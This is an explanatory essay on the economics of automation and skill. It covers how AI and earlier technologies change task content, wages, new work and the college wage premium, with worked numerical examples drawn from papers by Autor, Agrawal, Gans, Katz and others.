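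The model offers an explanation for what happened to the two groups of clerks in the opening section. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' average pay rose by 39 percent and their number fell by 32 percent, while inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent and their number rose by 175 percent. Autor and Thompson argue that computers mostly removed basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks' jobs and left the work of solving problems, which takes specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost some of their most demanding work, such as flagging items whose price had fallen below a government support level. They were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing, which more people can do.

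To see whether the pattern held more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of American jobs from 1977 and 2018 and matched them to wages in 303 occupations. To avoid relying on their own opinion of each task, they measured expertise by vocabulary. A task counts as expert if its description uses words that are rare in ordinary writing and belong mostly to one field, such as engineering or plumbing terms. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay on the same research, they report that when an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount by which occupations differ, its wages rose by 18 percent. Its employment fell.

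Changes in the number of tasks in an occupation had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks tended to grow and to pay more, as they would if demand for their work had risen. Occupations that lost tasks shrank, although their wages did not fall.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge another plausible explanation for the drop in the number of accounting clerks. Firms may need only so much bookkeeping, so they need fewer clerks when each works faster, as with an elasticity of 0.5. That doesn't easily explain the rise in pay, since shrinking demand would not normally raise it. But average pay could also have risen because the lowest-paid clerks left the occupation first.

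The effect can reverse within one occupation as the technology changes. Software took over most of the thinking in Amazon's warehouse jobs, which became easy to enter as the company hired huge numbers of workers. Amazon is now trying to replace much of the physical work with robots, and Autor and Thompson expect the remaining jobs to be fewer, more technical and better paid. The same task can also be hard in one occupation and easy in another. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant, so software that proofreads helps professors and threatens editorial assistants.

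Firms can also change which tasks a job includes, which Autor and Thompson's model does not cover. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that if the price of each level of expertise stays the same, wages depend on the most expert task in whatever job the firm creates. Keeping a senior job intact may protect the person in it while eliminating the junior job that used to supply the automated task. For example, if a law partner keeps the client work and has AI review the documents, the partner's job loses only a minor task, but the associate who did the reviewing may be out of work.

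### One worker's automation as another's opportunity

Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks earn less on average than their predecessors, but many of them could not have got the job in 1980. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, base their case for automation on workers like these. They were responding to economists who had urged AI researchers to build tools that extend human abilities instead of imitating them. Erik Brynjolfsson had called the danger of imitation the "Turing Trap", after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a machine that copies a rare skill can help everyone who lacked it.

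In their model, a unit of output takes one hour of a specialist task and one hour of an ordinary task. Suppose the unit is worth $100, everybody works two hours, and people without the specialist skill can earn $30 an hour elsewhere. Without AI, firms hire only specialists, who do both tasks and earn up to $100 for the two hours. Everyone else earns $60.

Now an AI system can do the specialist task for $40 a unit, so each worker can spend both hours on the ordinary task, which is enough for two units. But separating the tasks reduces output somewhat, because a person who does both learns things that help with each. If a quarter of the output is lost, each worker produces 1.5 units, worth $150 in total, and keeps $90 after paying $60 for the AI. With one specialist and two other workers, total pay rises from $220 to $270. The specialist loses $10 and each of the others gains $30.

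The result depends on several conditions. There must be enough people without the skill. With the same numbers, if every worker were a specialist, nobody would gain, and their pay would fall from as much as $100 to $90 if firms adopted the AI. The threat of adoption alone could be enough to lower specialists' pay. The AI must also be cheap. If it cost $60 a unit instead of $40, the worker would keep only $60, the same as in the outside job. Separating the tasks must not reduce output too much either. If half of the output were lost instead of a quarter, the worker would also keep only $60.

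Even AI that is cheap to run may not help ordinary workers if its owner has enough market power to charge a high price. If the system costs $40 a unit to run but its owner can charge $60, the owner takes the whole gain that would have gone to ordinary workers. Agrawal and colleagues say that whether this will happen is an open question. Their argument also depends on people continuing to do the ordinary task, which they would not do if AI could do both tasks.

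Their best-known example is the taxi. London cab drivers typically spent three or four years memorising the city's streets, and then phones made the same knowledge free. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but anyone with a car could now carry passengers. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. This comparison probably exaggerates the opportunity, because many Uber drivers work only a few hours a week. It also doesn't show whether they earn more than they would have earned elsewhere, which the model requires for them to gain.

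Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe an occupation's wages as the outcome of a race between productivity and scarcity. AI makes the people in an occupation more productive but also easier to replace with newcomers. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, present a model in which AI tools let workers take on tasks they lacked the skills for. Total output then depends heavily on bottleneck tasks that few people do, and inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks.

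### Projections for AI

Two research teams have tried to estimate how these forces will combine for AI. Both used a survey that has recorded the jobs and wages of the same group of Americans since 1979, and inferred from those records how good people are at different kinds of work. They then calculated what would happen to workers like these if AI took over or changed certain tasks, but neither team measured AI's actual effect on anyone's pay.

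Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, focus on differences between people in the same occupation. In their model, a worker's pay depends on their skill at each task, weighted by the time the task takes in the job. When AI takes over a task, that task's weight shifts to the remaining tasks.

Two hypothetical lawyers each spend half their time on documents and half with clients. The first scores 1.2 on documents and 0.8 with clients, and the second scores the reverse. The scores are in logarithms of pay, and both lawyers average 1.0, so they earn the same. If AI takes over the documents, the first lawyer's average drops to 0.8 and the second's rises to 1.2. The first then earns about 18 percent less and the second about 22 percent more, before counting any general change in lawyers' pay. Both had the same exposure to AI, since they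 did the same tasks for the same number of hours.

Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, into 38 types and used a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each type. They assumed that AI automates the tasks an earlier study had rated as fully automatable, which are mostly information processing. Under that assumption, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average, because AI takes over work they were not especially good at and they spend more time on what they do best. Many workers in highly exposed occupations chose those jobs because they were good at the tasks AI takes over, so this group loses on average. The payoff to social skills and skilled manual work rises, the payoff to analytical skills falls, and low earners gain slightly more than high earners.

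It is less certain who bears the losses. An earlier version of the paper, Freund and Mann (2025), held the prices of each occupation's output fixed. It found that people who were good at processing information left the exposed office jobs and took large pay cuts, while those who stayed mostly gained. The 2026 version lets prices adjust, and in it the largest losses as well as the largest gains go to people who stay. The losers stay because the other jobs they could take have been transformed in the same way. Both versions treat a worker's skills as fixed, so a document specialist never learns to handle clients, which is probably too pessimistic over a whole career.

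The model in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) does allow for learning on the job. It also separates three ways AI can change a task. AI can augment the task, which makes everyone faster at it, automate it, so that a machine does it, or simplify it, which lowers the skill it requires and so helps less skilled workers most. For example, if AI drafts a legal letter, a clerk who couldn't have written the letter alone may be able to finish it, while an experienced lawyer saves a little time.

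They used language models to rate how far AI could augment, automate or simplify each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of pay near the top of the wage distribution (the 90th percentile) to pay near the bottom (the 10th) falls by 24 percent, for example from 5 to 3.8. Augmentation and automation cause most of the rise in average wages but have little effect on inequality. Simplification causes most of the fall in inequality, by opening jobs to people who lacked the skills for them.

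Relative pay often falls the most in the occupations that gain the most workers, as Autor and Thompson found for inventory clerks. Verbal skills lose the most value, while mathematical and manual skills keep much of theirs. Simplification also lowers average skill, though this takes longer to appear. People build skill by doing work that is slightly too hard for them, so they learn less when the work gets easier.

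The two models disagree about the effect of automation itself. Freund and Mann find that it can leave some people in an office better off and others worse off, even if AI does nothing to make the remaining tasks easier. Althoff and Reichardt find that automation barely changes relative wages, and that most of the redistribution comes from AI making tasks simpler. In Freund and Mann's model, a skilled worker whose job is partly automated gains if the remaining tasks suit them. In Althoff and Reichardt's, that worker also has to compete with newcomers who can now do those tasks with AI's help.

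The large average wage gain in Althoff and Reichardt's model depends on everybody using AI. In practice, less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it, so Althoff and Reichardt reran the moderate scenario with an adoption cost that is highest for those workers. The ratio between high and low pay still fell, but by 15 percent instead of 24, and the rise in average wages shrank from 28 percent to 0.3 percent.

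## Why people who can direct a new technology are paid more

People differ in how quickly they take up a new technology, as in Althoff and Reichardt's projections. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) used that difference to explain why education pays. They ranked jobs by how much each requires adapting to change, whereas economists at the time usually assumed that schooling makes a person better at a fixed job. They put running a power saw and diagnosing a fault in a car at the bottom, because the worker keeps making the same kinds of decisions. Managing production ranks higher, because new methods keep arriving and someone has to decide which are worth adopting.

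Nelson and Phelps drew their evidence from American farming, where farmers with more schooling tended to adopt profitable new methods earlier. They thought these farmers could make better use of advice from farm journals and seed companies, and so made fewer mistakes in choosing methods. It was sensible for a farmer who got little from the journals to wait until a better-educated friend had profited from a new method. Nelson and Phelps admit that some farmers were probably both educated and progressive because they grew up in prosperous, progressive families, so schooling may not fully explain why they adopted new methods earlier.

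### Closing the gap to best practice

In their main model, T is best practice, the level of technology that everybody would use if new methods spread instantly. It grows at a steady rate g. A is the level that a particular farmer actually uses. Each year the farmer closes a fraction f of the gap, and f rises with education:

change in A per year = f × (T − A)

A farmer who is far behind has a lot to copy and improves quickly, while one who is close behind improves slowly. The gap therefore settles at the size where A grows exactly as fast as T. At that point g × A = f × (T − A), which rearranges to:

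A/T = f/(f + g)

Suppose a well-educated farmer closes 10 percent of the gap each year and a less educated one closes 5 percent.

| Growth of best practice (g) | A/T when f = 0.10 | A/T when f = 0.05 | Lead of the better-educated farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 2% a year | 83% | 71% | 17% |
| 5% a year | 67% | 50% | 33% |

The faster methods change, the more education is worth. If methods stopped changing, both farmers would eventually catch up and the more educated farmer's lead would disappear, whereas in the usual theory education would keep its value forever. In the long run both farmers improve at the same rate, so education shortens a farmer's lag but does not speed up growth.

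The lead also takes time to build up. If g rises from 2 to 5 percent, both farmers at first keep improving by about 2 percent a year, because neither has yet fallen further behind. The lead is 22 percent after ten years and 28 percent after twenty. If best practice instead doubled overnight and then went back to growing at 2 percent, the lead would rise to about 32 percent within ten years, then shrink as the slower farmer caught up, and eventually return to 17 percent. In both cases the lead takes years to grow after the technology improves, even though no machine has replaced anybody. A late rise in pay for people who direct a technology is therefore weak evidence that automation had to come first.

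The model covers only people who choose the methods. A farmer who owns the farm keeps the income from better methods, but an employee shares in it only if employers compete for people with the same ability. Nelson and Phelps also pointed out that imitators learn from innovators, so part of the gain goes to people who took none of the risk.

### Early tests of the idea

Theodore Schultz, an economist who had studied poor farmers, extended the argument from farm managers to everyone. *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria* (1974), which he developed into a journal article in 1975, presents schooling as one source of the ability to cope with economic change. A disequilibrium is a period when conditions have shifted and people's old way of using their time and money is no longer the best one. For instance, a new variety of wheat may need more fertiliser, so a farmer who plants it and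 changes nothing else loses money. People differ in how soon they notice a change, work out what to do and do it. That ability earns nothing where conditions have stayed the same for generations. *T.W. Schultz and the Human-Capital Approach to Entrepreneurship*, by Klein and Cook, treats this as a theory of entrepreneurship, though Schultz used that word for what students and households do as well as for running a business.

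*The Comparative Advantage of Educated Workers in Implementing New Technology* (Bartel and Lichtenberg, 1987) was an early test outside farming. It studied 61 American manufacturing industries in 1960, 1970 and 1980, and measured how new each industry's technology was by the age of its plant and equipment. As the equipment aged, demand for highly educated workers fell relative to demand for others. The age of the equipment mattered more than the age of the buildings, and the effect was larger in industries that spent heavily on research. The study compared each industry with its own average, so permanent differences between industries could not produce the result.

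Bartel and Lichtenberg argue that nobody knows at first how to do a job well with a new technology, and educated workers are better at finding out. Once the work becomes routine, employers need them less. An earlier working paper (Bartel and Lichtenberg 1985) gives two examples. Many early computer programmers had doctorates in mathematics, but by the late 1960s employers were hiring high-school graduates. Chemical engineers had to watch the vats in which manufacturers grew crystals for transistors, until firms perfected the process and less educated workers took over.

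The cause might also run the other way, since educated managers buy new equipment sooner, as Nelson and Phelps had argued. Bartel and Lichtenberg reply that such decision-makers are a very small part of an industry's workforce. Their test measured educated workers' share of the wage bill, which could rise because firms hired more of them at the same pay. Their later paper, *Technical Change, Learning, and Wages* (Bartel and Lichtenberg, 1988), looked at pay directly and found that industries with faster technical change paid more to workers of the same age and education. The pay gap between highly educated and less educated workers was also widest in those industries, especially for recent graduates.

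### Technologies that are hard or easy to learn

Nelson and Phelps assumed that new methods favour educated people. Francesco Caselli dropped that assumption in *Technological Revolutions* (1999). In his model, each type of machine requires its own skill, and the cost of learning a skill varies from person to person. A new technology is skill-biased if its skill costs more to learn than those for existing machines, and de-skilling if it costs less.

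Suppose everyone earns $20 an hour on the old machines, and work on a new machine pays $28 before the cost of learning to use it. Spread over a career, that cost is $3 an hour for a quick learner and $10 for a slow one. The quick learner switches and keeps $25. The slow learner would keep only $18, and so stays with the old machine. Investors then move their money to the new machines, where it earns more, and the slow learner's equipment gets older and scarcer. Pay on the old machines might fall to $19. The slow learner now earns less than before and is further behind the quick learner, although no machine has taken over any of the slow learner's tasks.

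If the new machine cost everyone only $1 an hour to learn, all of them would switch and earn $27, and the quick learner's advantage would disappear. Whether a technology widens pay gaps therefore depends on the cost of learning to use it, not on how advanced it is. An assembly line, for example, can be very advanced but need not widen pay gaps if new workers can learn their jobs easily.

*General Purpose Technology and Wage Inequality* (Philippe Aghion, Peter Howitt and Giovanni Violante, 2002) offers an explanation for why pay had become more unequal among people with the same schooling. Workers in the model start out alike, but only some turn out to be able to work with the newest machines, and these adaptable workers earn more while they are scarce. A general-purpose technology strengthens this effect because what workers learn on one machine is useful on others that run on the same technology,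 so adaptable workers keep their advantage when they move between machines. Firms can also refit old equipment to the new technology, which gives adaptable workers more machines to use.

### Schooling, ability, youth or luck

These economists all expect rapid change to raise pay for people who cope with it well, but they disagree about who those people are. Pay records would show different patterns depending on which economists are right.

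| Who gains | What pay records would show |
|---|---|
| People with more schooling | The college premium rises |
| Quick learners, whatever their schooling | Pay spreads out among people with the same schooling, and the same people stay ahead |
| Young people | The experience premium falls |
| People who happen to be in the right place | Pay spreads out among similar people, but individuals often change places |

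Nelson and Phelps, like Schultz, stress schooling, Caselli stresses the cost of learning, and chance plays the largest part in the 2002 model. Bartel and Lichtenberg's later paper finds higher pay for recent graduates, which could reflect either schooling or youth. Bartel and Lichtenberg's 1985 paper leaves open whether schools make people better learners or better learners stay in school longer. Sending more people to college would spread the gain in the first case but do little in the second.

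Schooling cannot be the whole explanation, because much of the earnings inequality in the United States is among people with the same level of education. But pay can also diverge among similar people for reasons unrelated to technology, such as differences between employers, so this inequality is not enough to show which of the other three explanations is right.

### Doing, noticing and knowing what a result is worth

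Most of these models treat adapting as a single ability. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) instead separates three skills that an engineer or a doctor uses with a computer or an AI system.

- **Implementation skill** is the ability to carry out an improvement, such as drawing a part accurately.
- **Opportunity judgment** is noticing where an improvement is possible, such as seeing that the part could be lighter.
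- **Payoff judgment** is knowing what a result is worth and what to do about it, such as choosing the right treatment once the diagnosis is known.

The second and third make up much of what it means to direct a technology.

In the model, a person improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round they notice a possible improvement with probability γ and, if they do, decide how much effort to put into it. The work is finished the first time they notice nothing to improve. On average they make γ/(1 − γ) improvements, which is three if γ is 0.75, four if it is 0.8 and nine if it is 0.9. Suppose design software makes each improvement worth $10 more, after subtracting the effort. Designers with these three values of γ gain an average of $30, $40 and $90. Noticing opportunities always complements the tool in this model, because each opportunity is another chance to use it.

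Implementation skill works the other way. The software does some of the drawing, which saves a poor draughtsman more time than a good one.

Payoff judgment usually complements the tool. Suppose an AI system raises the share of correct diagnoses from 70 to 90 percent. A doctor who knows a treatment for nine in ten of the conditions can treat 18 more patients in every hundred correctly, while a doctor who knows one for only half can treat 10 more. But people put in less effort when they have a tool, and if they cut back so much that the results get worse, someone with good payoff judgment has fewer correct results to act on.

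Agrawal and colleagues point to a study by Florenta Teodoridis (2018) of academic research after Microsoft released the Kinect, a cheap motion sensor for its Xbox games console. Specialists in machine vision published less once other researchers could use the device, while generalists who could see uses for it benefited. Desktop publishing moved control of a page from typesetters to editors. These examples show who did or controlled the work, but not what they earned. The link to pay comes from the model's assumption that workers earn the value they produce.

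### Why gaps first narrow and then widen

Agrawal and colleagues use the model to work out what happens to pay gaps as a tool improves. Suppose there are four workers, two who implement improvements quickly and two who are half as quick. In each pair, one worker notices four improvements and the other notices three. Without a tool, each improvement is worth $80 to a quick worker and $40 to a slow one, after subtracting the effort.

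An early tool does part of the implementing. That part would have cost a quick worker $20 of effort and a slow worker, who takes twice as long, $40. With this tool, an improvement is worth $100 to the quick worker and $80 to the slow one. An advanced tool does all the implementing, so an improvement is worth the same to both, say $240.

| Worker | No tool | Early tool | Advanced tool |
|---|---|---|---|
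| Quick, notices four | $320 | $400 | $960 |
| Quick, notices three | $240 | $300 | $720 |
| Slow, notices four | $160 | $320 | $960 |
| Slow, notices three | $120 | $240 | $720 |
| Highest minus lowest | $200 | $160 | $240 |

The early tool narrows the pay gap because it replaces a skill that only some workers had. As the tool gets better, there is less of that skill left to replace, but each additional improvement a worker notices is worth more. The pay gap widens again, now between different people. The slow worker with good judgment starts third in pay and ends up level with the best paid.

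Pay gaps narrow first only if workers differ enough in implementation skill relative to their differences in judgment. If all four were equally quick, the dollar gaps would widen from the start. The later widening depends on differences in judgment, because if all four had the same judgment, the gap would close and stay closed. The paper's formula does produce a widening phase even then, but it begins only when the tool is so good that the slowest worker's ideal effort would be negative, which is impossible.

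The pay gap widens in dollars but not in percentages. In the table, noticing four improvements instead of three raises pay by 33 percent at every stage, while the premium for being quick falls from 100 percent to 25 percent and then to zero. The best-paid worker earns 2.7 times as much as the worst-paid without a tool and 1.3 times as much with the advanced one. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that relative inequality can fall while the dollar gap grows. Anyone looking for their result in a skill premium, which is a percentage, could miss it. Agrawal and colleagues add that a tool might widen gaps further by making payoff judgment more valuable, though this cannot happen under the formulas behind this result.

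Agrawal and colleagues suggest that computers raised inequality because people differed more in judgment than in implementation skill. They read the early experiments with AI, most of which found that less skilled workers gained the most, as a possible first phase. Both readings are reasonable, but Agrawal and colleagues fitted their model to existing findings, so those findings don't test it. A test would follow one group of workers while their tools improved and see whether the gaps between them reopened.

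Workers' skills are fixed in this model, but in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), people can gain skill through effort. They also differ in AI literacy, the ability to judge whether an AI system's output is good. Above a certain level of AI assistance, those who start ahead put in more effort and build more skill, while others put in less and fall back, so the population can split into separate groups. This can happen even if the AI never improves, so gaps can widen over time without the AI having reached an advanced stage.

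### New work

Finding a new use for a technology can also create an occupation. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 American census and as "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910. By 1950, enough people designed aircraft that the Census Bureau listed "Airplane designer" as a separate job title.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) used those lists to measure new work from 1940 to 2018. People describe their jobs on the census form in their own words, and Bureau staff use an index of tens of thousands of titles to classify the answers. When staff keep meeting a job that matches no title, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and removed titles that only reworded old ones. They did not count "Software applications developer", for example, because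 "Software developer" was already there. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000, "Sommelier" in 2010 and "Cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. People had done all three jobs earlier, so the date a title enters the index shows when the speciality became common.

To find out where new job titles come from, *New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018* compared the text of American patents issued since 1920 with two descriptions of each occupation. The paper counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers carry out. For example, a 1976 patent for a mail-processing machine matched the tasks of mail handlers. The paper counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled the occupation's list of job titles, which describes what the occupation produces. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the group that includes fingernail technicians.

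An occupation with 10 percent more augmentation patents gained new job titles about 1.8 percent faster over a decade. Automation patents had no reliable effect once Autor and colleagues accounted for augmentation. To check that the patents caused the new work rather than the reverse, they also looked only at patents that grew out of breakthroughs two decades earlier. Augmentation still led to new titles and more employment, while automation reduced employment and created no new titles. The damage from automation grew after 1980, but the benefit from augmentation did not.

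One invention can automate some people's work and augment other people's, as the spreadsheet did. A patent for storing confidential information counted as augmentation for computer systems analysts and as automation for billing clerks. But occupations with many augmentation patents also tended to have many automation patents. The correlation between the two was 0.63 for 1940–1980 and 0.74 for 1980–2018, where 1 is a perfect match. That suggests automation and new work often arrive in the same occupation within the same few decades, rather than one clearly before the other. Each correlation covers about forty years, however, so it could hide a shorter sequence within a single technology.

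Factors other than invention also affect how much new work appears. In the same study, competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new job titles in exposed occupations, and changes in the population's age structure sped it up in others. Many of the new jobs for people without degrees since 1980 have been in personal services, which few inventions affected. Conference planners and drama therapists, for example, have new job titles but don't direct any new technology.

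### How many people do new work, and what it pays

Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of Americans in 2018 worked in job titles added since 1940. They inferred this from the titles, assuming that if 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, 5 percent of its workers did new work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work*, used what individual people wrote on their forms and found that the older method overstates new work. For titles added since 1970, the older method puts about one in three workers in new work, compared with 18.3 percent based on the forms. The 60 percent estimate covers a longer period but rests on the same assumption, so it is probably too high as well.

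An AI model identified which new job titles were linked to technology, such as database administrator. Human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of its labels in a sample. About a third of workers in new jobs, or 6 percent of all workers, had one of these titles. The titles are the closest match to jobs created by directing a technology, but they leave out people who direct one under an old title, such as accountants who use spreadsheets.

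On average, people in new work earned about 17 percent more than others in 2011–2023. Most of that gap exists because new job titles now appear mainly in occupations that already pay well. Before 1980 they were common in factory and clerical work in the middle of the pay scale, but since then they have appeared mostly in the professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. When Autor and colleagues compared people in the same detailed occupation, industry and county with similar schooling and age, the premium was 1.8 percent. It was 3.9 percent for titles linked to technology and 1 percent for the rest.

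These premiums are small. If 6 percent of workers earn 3.9 percent more, the direct effect on the average wage is about a quarter of one percent. New work may matter more by giving people who lost old tasks something else to do. Comparing pay within an occupation does not measure that effect, or any rise in pay that a new technology brings to everyone in the occupation.

Evidence on who gets new work bears on the disagreement over schooling, ability, youth and luck. Workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than high-school graduates in similar circumstances, and workers under 30 were more likely to do it than older ones. New work also tends to go to the same people again. Autor and colleagues linked census records from 1940 and 1950 and found that 19 percent of people in new work in 1940 were in new work ten years later, compared with 7 percent of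 everyone else. People who had been in new work in 1940 also earned about 1 percent more in 1950 than similar people who had not, whatever job they held by then. Chance alone would not produce this persistence, but ability, skills learned in the first new job, or both could.

The local economy can also affect who moves into new work. During the Second World War, the American government paid for large factories in some counties. By 1950, the share of workers in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in comparable ones, when the overall share was about 7 percent. The two groups of counties had not differed in this way in 1940. Nearly all of the 1950 difference was in job titles linked to technology. People who already lived in the chosen counties were more likely to move into new work.

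The premium depends strongly on how new the title is. Relative to jobs that existed in 1970, and again comparing similar people, workers in 2011–2023 earned the following:

| When the title was added | Linked to technology | Other new work |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 9.6% more | 3.1% more |
| 1980–2000 | 4.0% more | 0.9% more |
| 1970–1980 | about the same | 1.3% less |

All the figures come from the same years, so they cannot show directly that any one job's premium fell as it aged. The newest jobs might instead have started with higher pay than older jobs did. Autor and colleagues think a decline is more likely, because the premium falls with age in both columns and there is no obvious reason why new jobs of both kinds would have become inherently better paid. They could not tell how much of the decline came from more people learning the skills and how much from employers needing those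 skills less.

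## Why the premium shrinks when more people learn the skill

Economists usually try to separate the effects of wider supply of a skill and weaker demand for it with a model called the race between education and technology. Jan Tinbergen described the race in 1974, Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy fitted the model to American wages in 1992, and Claudia Goldin and Katz made it the subject of a 2008 book. In the model, new technology raises demand for skilled workers while schools and colleges add to their supply, and whether the premium rises or falls depends on which grows faster.

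### The race as a formula

Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, treat the whole economy as if two groups of workers produced a single output, Q:

Q = [α(aS)^ρ + (1 − α)(bU)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

S and U are the amounts of skilled and unskilled labour, a and b measure how productive each group is, and α is the share of work that goes to skilled workers. ρ sets how easily one group can replace the other, and economists usually restate it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 1.6 and the relative wage of skilled workers falls by one percent, employers use about 1.6 percent more of them relative to unskilled workers.

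The model assumes that employers pay each group what one more hour of its labour adds to output. For skilled workers that is Q^(1 − ρ) × α × a^ρ × S^(ρ − 1), and the expression for unskilled workers has the same form. Dividing one by the other removes Q:

wₛ/wᵤ = [α/(1 − α)] × (a/b)^ρ × (S/U)^(−1/σ)

Taking logarithms and putting everything that depends on technology into one term, D, gives the formula for the race:

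ln(wₛ/wᵤ) = [D − ln(S/U)]/σ

D is the demand for skill. It rises when firms shift work toward skilled workers. If σ is above 1, it also rises when technology makes skilled workers more productive relative to everyone else.

Suppose σ is 1.6 and demand for skill grows by 4 log points (roughly 4 percent) a year. The change in the premium then depends on how fast the supply of skill grows.

| Growth in relative supply per year | Change in the log premium per year |
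|---|---|
| 2 log points | (4 − 2)/1.6 = +1.25 |
| 4 log points | (4 − 4)/1.6 = 0 |
| 5 log points | (4 − 5)/1.6 ≈ −0.6 |

If skilled workers initially earn 65 percent more, ten years under the conditions in the first row would raise the premium to 87 percent, and ten years under those in the last row would lower it to 55 percent. In the last row, the technology stays just as useful and demand for skilled workers grows every year, but the supply of college graduates grows faster.

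Autor and colleagues estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between skilled and less skilled workers, at about 1.62 from American data for 1914 to 2017, counting college graduates and half of those with some college as skilled. At that value, a 10 percent rise in the relative supply of skilled workers lowers their relative wage by around 6 percent.

### Two centuries of American pay

Clerks' pay rose relative to production workers' pay through the nineteenth century. Katz attributes this to the move from artisans' shops to larger factories, which increased demand for educated workers when most young Americans had no access to a high school. Communities began building high schools in large numbers around 1910, and by 1940 the typical young person was finishing one. Between 1910 and 1960 the premiums for white-collar work and for a high-school diploma fell substantially. More schooling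 contributed to the fall, but strong unions, scarce labour and government pressure on wages also compressed pay in the 1940s.

The college premium fell from 1914 to 1950, recovered in the 1950s and 1960s, and dipped in the 1970s, when large numbers of new graduates entered the labour market. It then rose steeply from 1980. Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of schooling by age 30 than those born in 1876, but schooling rose by only 1.1 years among people born over the next 42 years.

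Autor and colleagues used the formula to compare the decades before and after 1979. Relative supply grew by 3.1 percent a year from 1939 to 1979, and the log premium fell slightly. From 1979 to 2017 supply grew by only 2.1 percent a year, and the premium rose from about 49 to 96 percent. The formula implies that demand grew by about 2.7 percent a year in the first period and 3.3 percent in the second. Slower growth in supply therefore explains 62 percent of the turnaround, and faster growth in demand explains the rest. Katz puts supply's share at about three quarters in his 2025 update.

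How much computers contributed to the faster growth in demand for skill is disputed, but the period shows that the premium can keep rising for decades while a technology spreads if schooling doesn't keep up.

The college premium then stopped rising. In Katz's series it has been flat since 2015. *What happened to the college wage premium?* (McKay, 2025) describes another series, in which the premium doubled from 39 percent in 1980 to 79 percent in 2000 and was slightly lower in 2023. The two series differ on when the rise ended, but neither shows a rise in the past ten years. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports on a study by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, which found a fall from about 87 percent in 2022 to 78 percent in 2026.

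### A poor record of prediction

Katz found that the model now overpredicts the premium, most clearly since the pandemic. He lists remote work, AI, tight labour markets and inflation as possible reasons, but the problem is older than any of these. Francis (2026), in *Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology*, shows that the 1992 version, fitted to 1963–1987, predicted a much larger rise after 1992 than occurred. Katz and two co-authors had noticed this in 2008 and responded by letting demand in the model grow more slowly after 1992. Goldin and Katz's preferred version, fitted to data up to 2005, then predicted a surge from 2006 to 2023, but the premium barely moved.

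Nobody measures D directly. Economists usually assume that it grows along a smooth trend, and they change the trend when it fits the data badly. In Goldin and Katz's preferred version, demand for graduates grew 1.5 percent a year until 1959, 4.4 percent until 1992 and 3 percent after that, although most of their book describes demand as steady. Francis calculates that supply explains about 15 percent of the variation in the premium, and the trends and breaks around 80 percent. He also finds that the premium doesn't respond detectably when supply grows faster from one year to the next.

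Those tests can't rule out an effect of supply. Francis concedes that they have little statistical power in a series of about sixty years, and schooling may affect wages too slowly to show up in annual changes. But the tests weaken the case for forecasting with the model. When the premium is lower than predicted, we can't tell from the formula alone whether demand fell or the value of σ was wrong.

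Two groups of economists think the premium plateaued because σ changed. One group, Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, argues that since about 2000 it has become easier to replace graduates with high-school-educated workers. In the 1980s firms mostly kept hiring graduates as their pay rose, but by the 2000s they were more willing to switch. Growth in the supply of graduates can't explain the plateau by itself, because it pushed the premium down by about as much in the 1980s, when the premium was rising.

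The Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025) uses a σ of 5 for the whole period since 1963. The higher σ is, the less an increase in the supply of graduates shrinks the premium. If graduates went from a third to two thirds of the workforce, the ratio of graduates to others would quadruple. Their relative wage would fall by 60 percent if σ were 1.5 (4^(−1/1.5) ≈ 0.40), but by only 24 percent if σ were 5 (4^(−1/5) ≈ 0.76). In the earlier example, where supply outgrows demand by one log point a year, the premium would fall by 0.2 log points a year with a σ of 5, instead of 0.6.

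The argument for a σ of 5 is that a σ of 1.5 implies absurd changes in productivity. If two workers without degrees could replace one graduate in the 1960s, it would now take 96. This calculation attributes all the growth in demand to changes in each group's efficiency. In the formula above, demand can also grow because firms move work from one group to the other, which raises α and does not require a 48-fold gain in efficiency.

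### When the skill becomes ordinary

People can also learn to direct a technology without going to college, once somebody has worked out how to teach it. Bessen (2015) argues that this can take a long time. Schools don't know what to teach while a new technology keeps changing, and because each firm uses its own version, what a worker learns in one job is worth little to the next employer.

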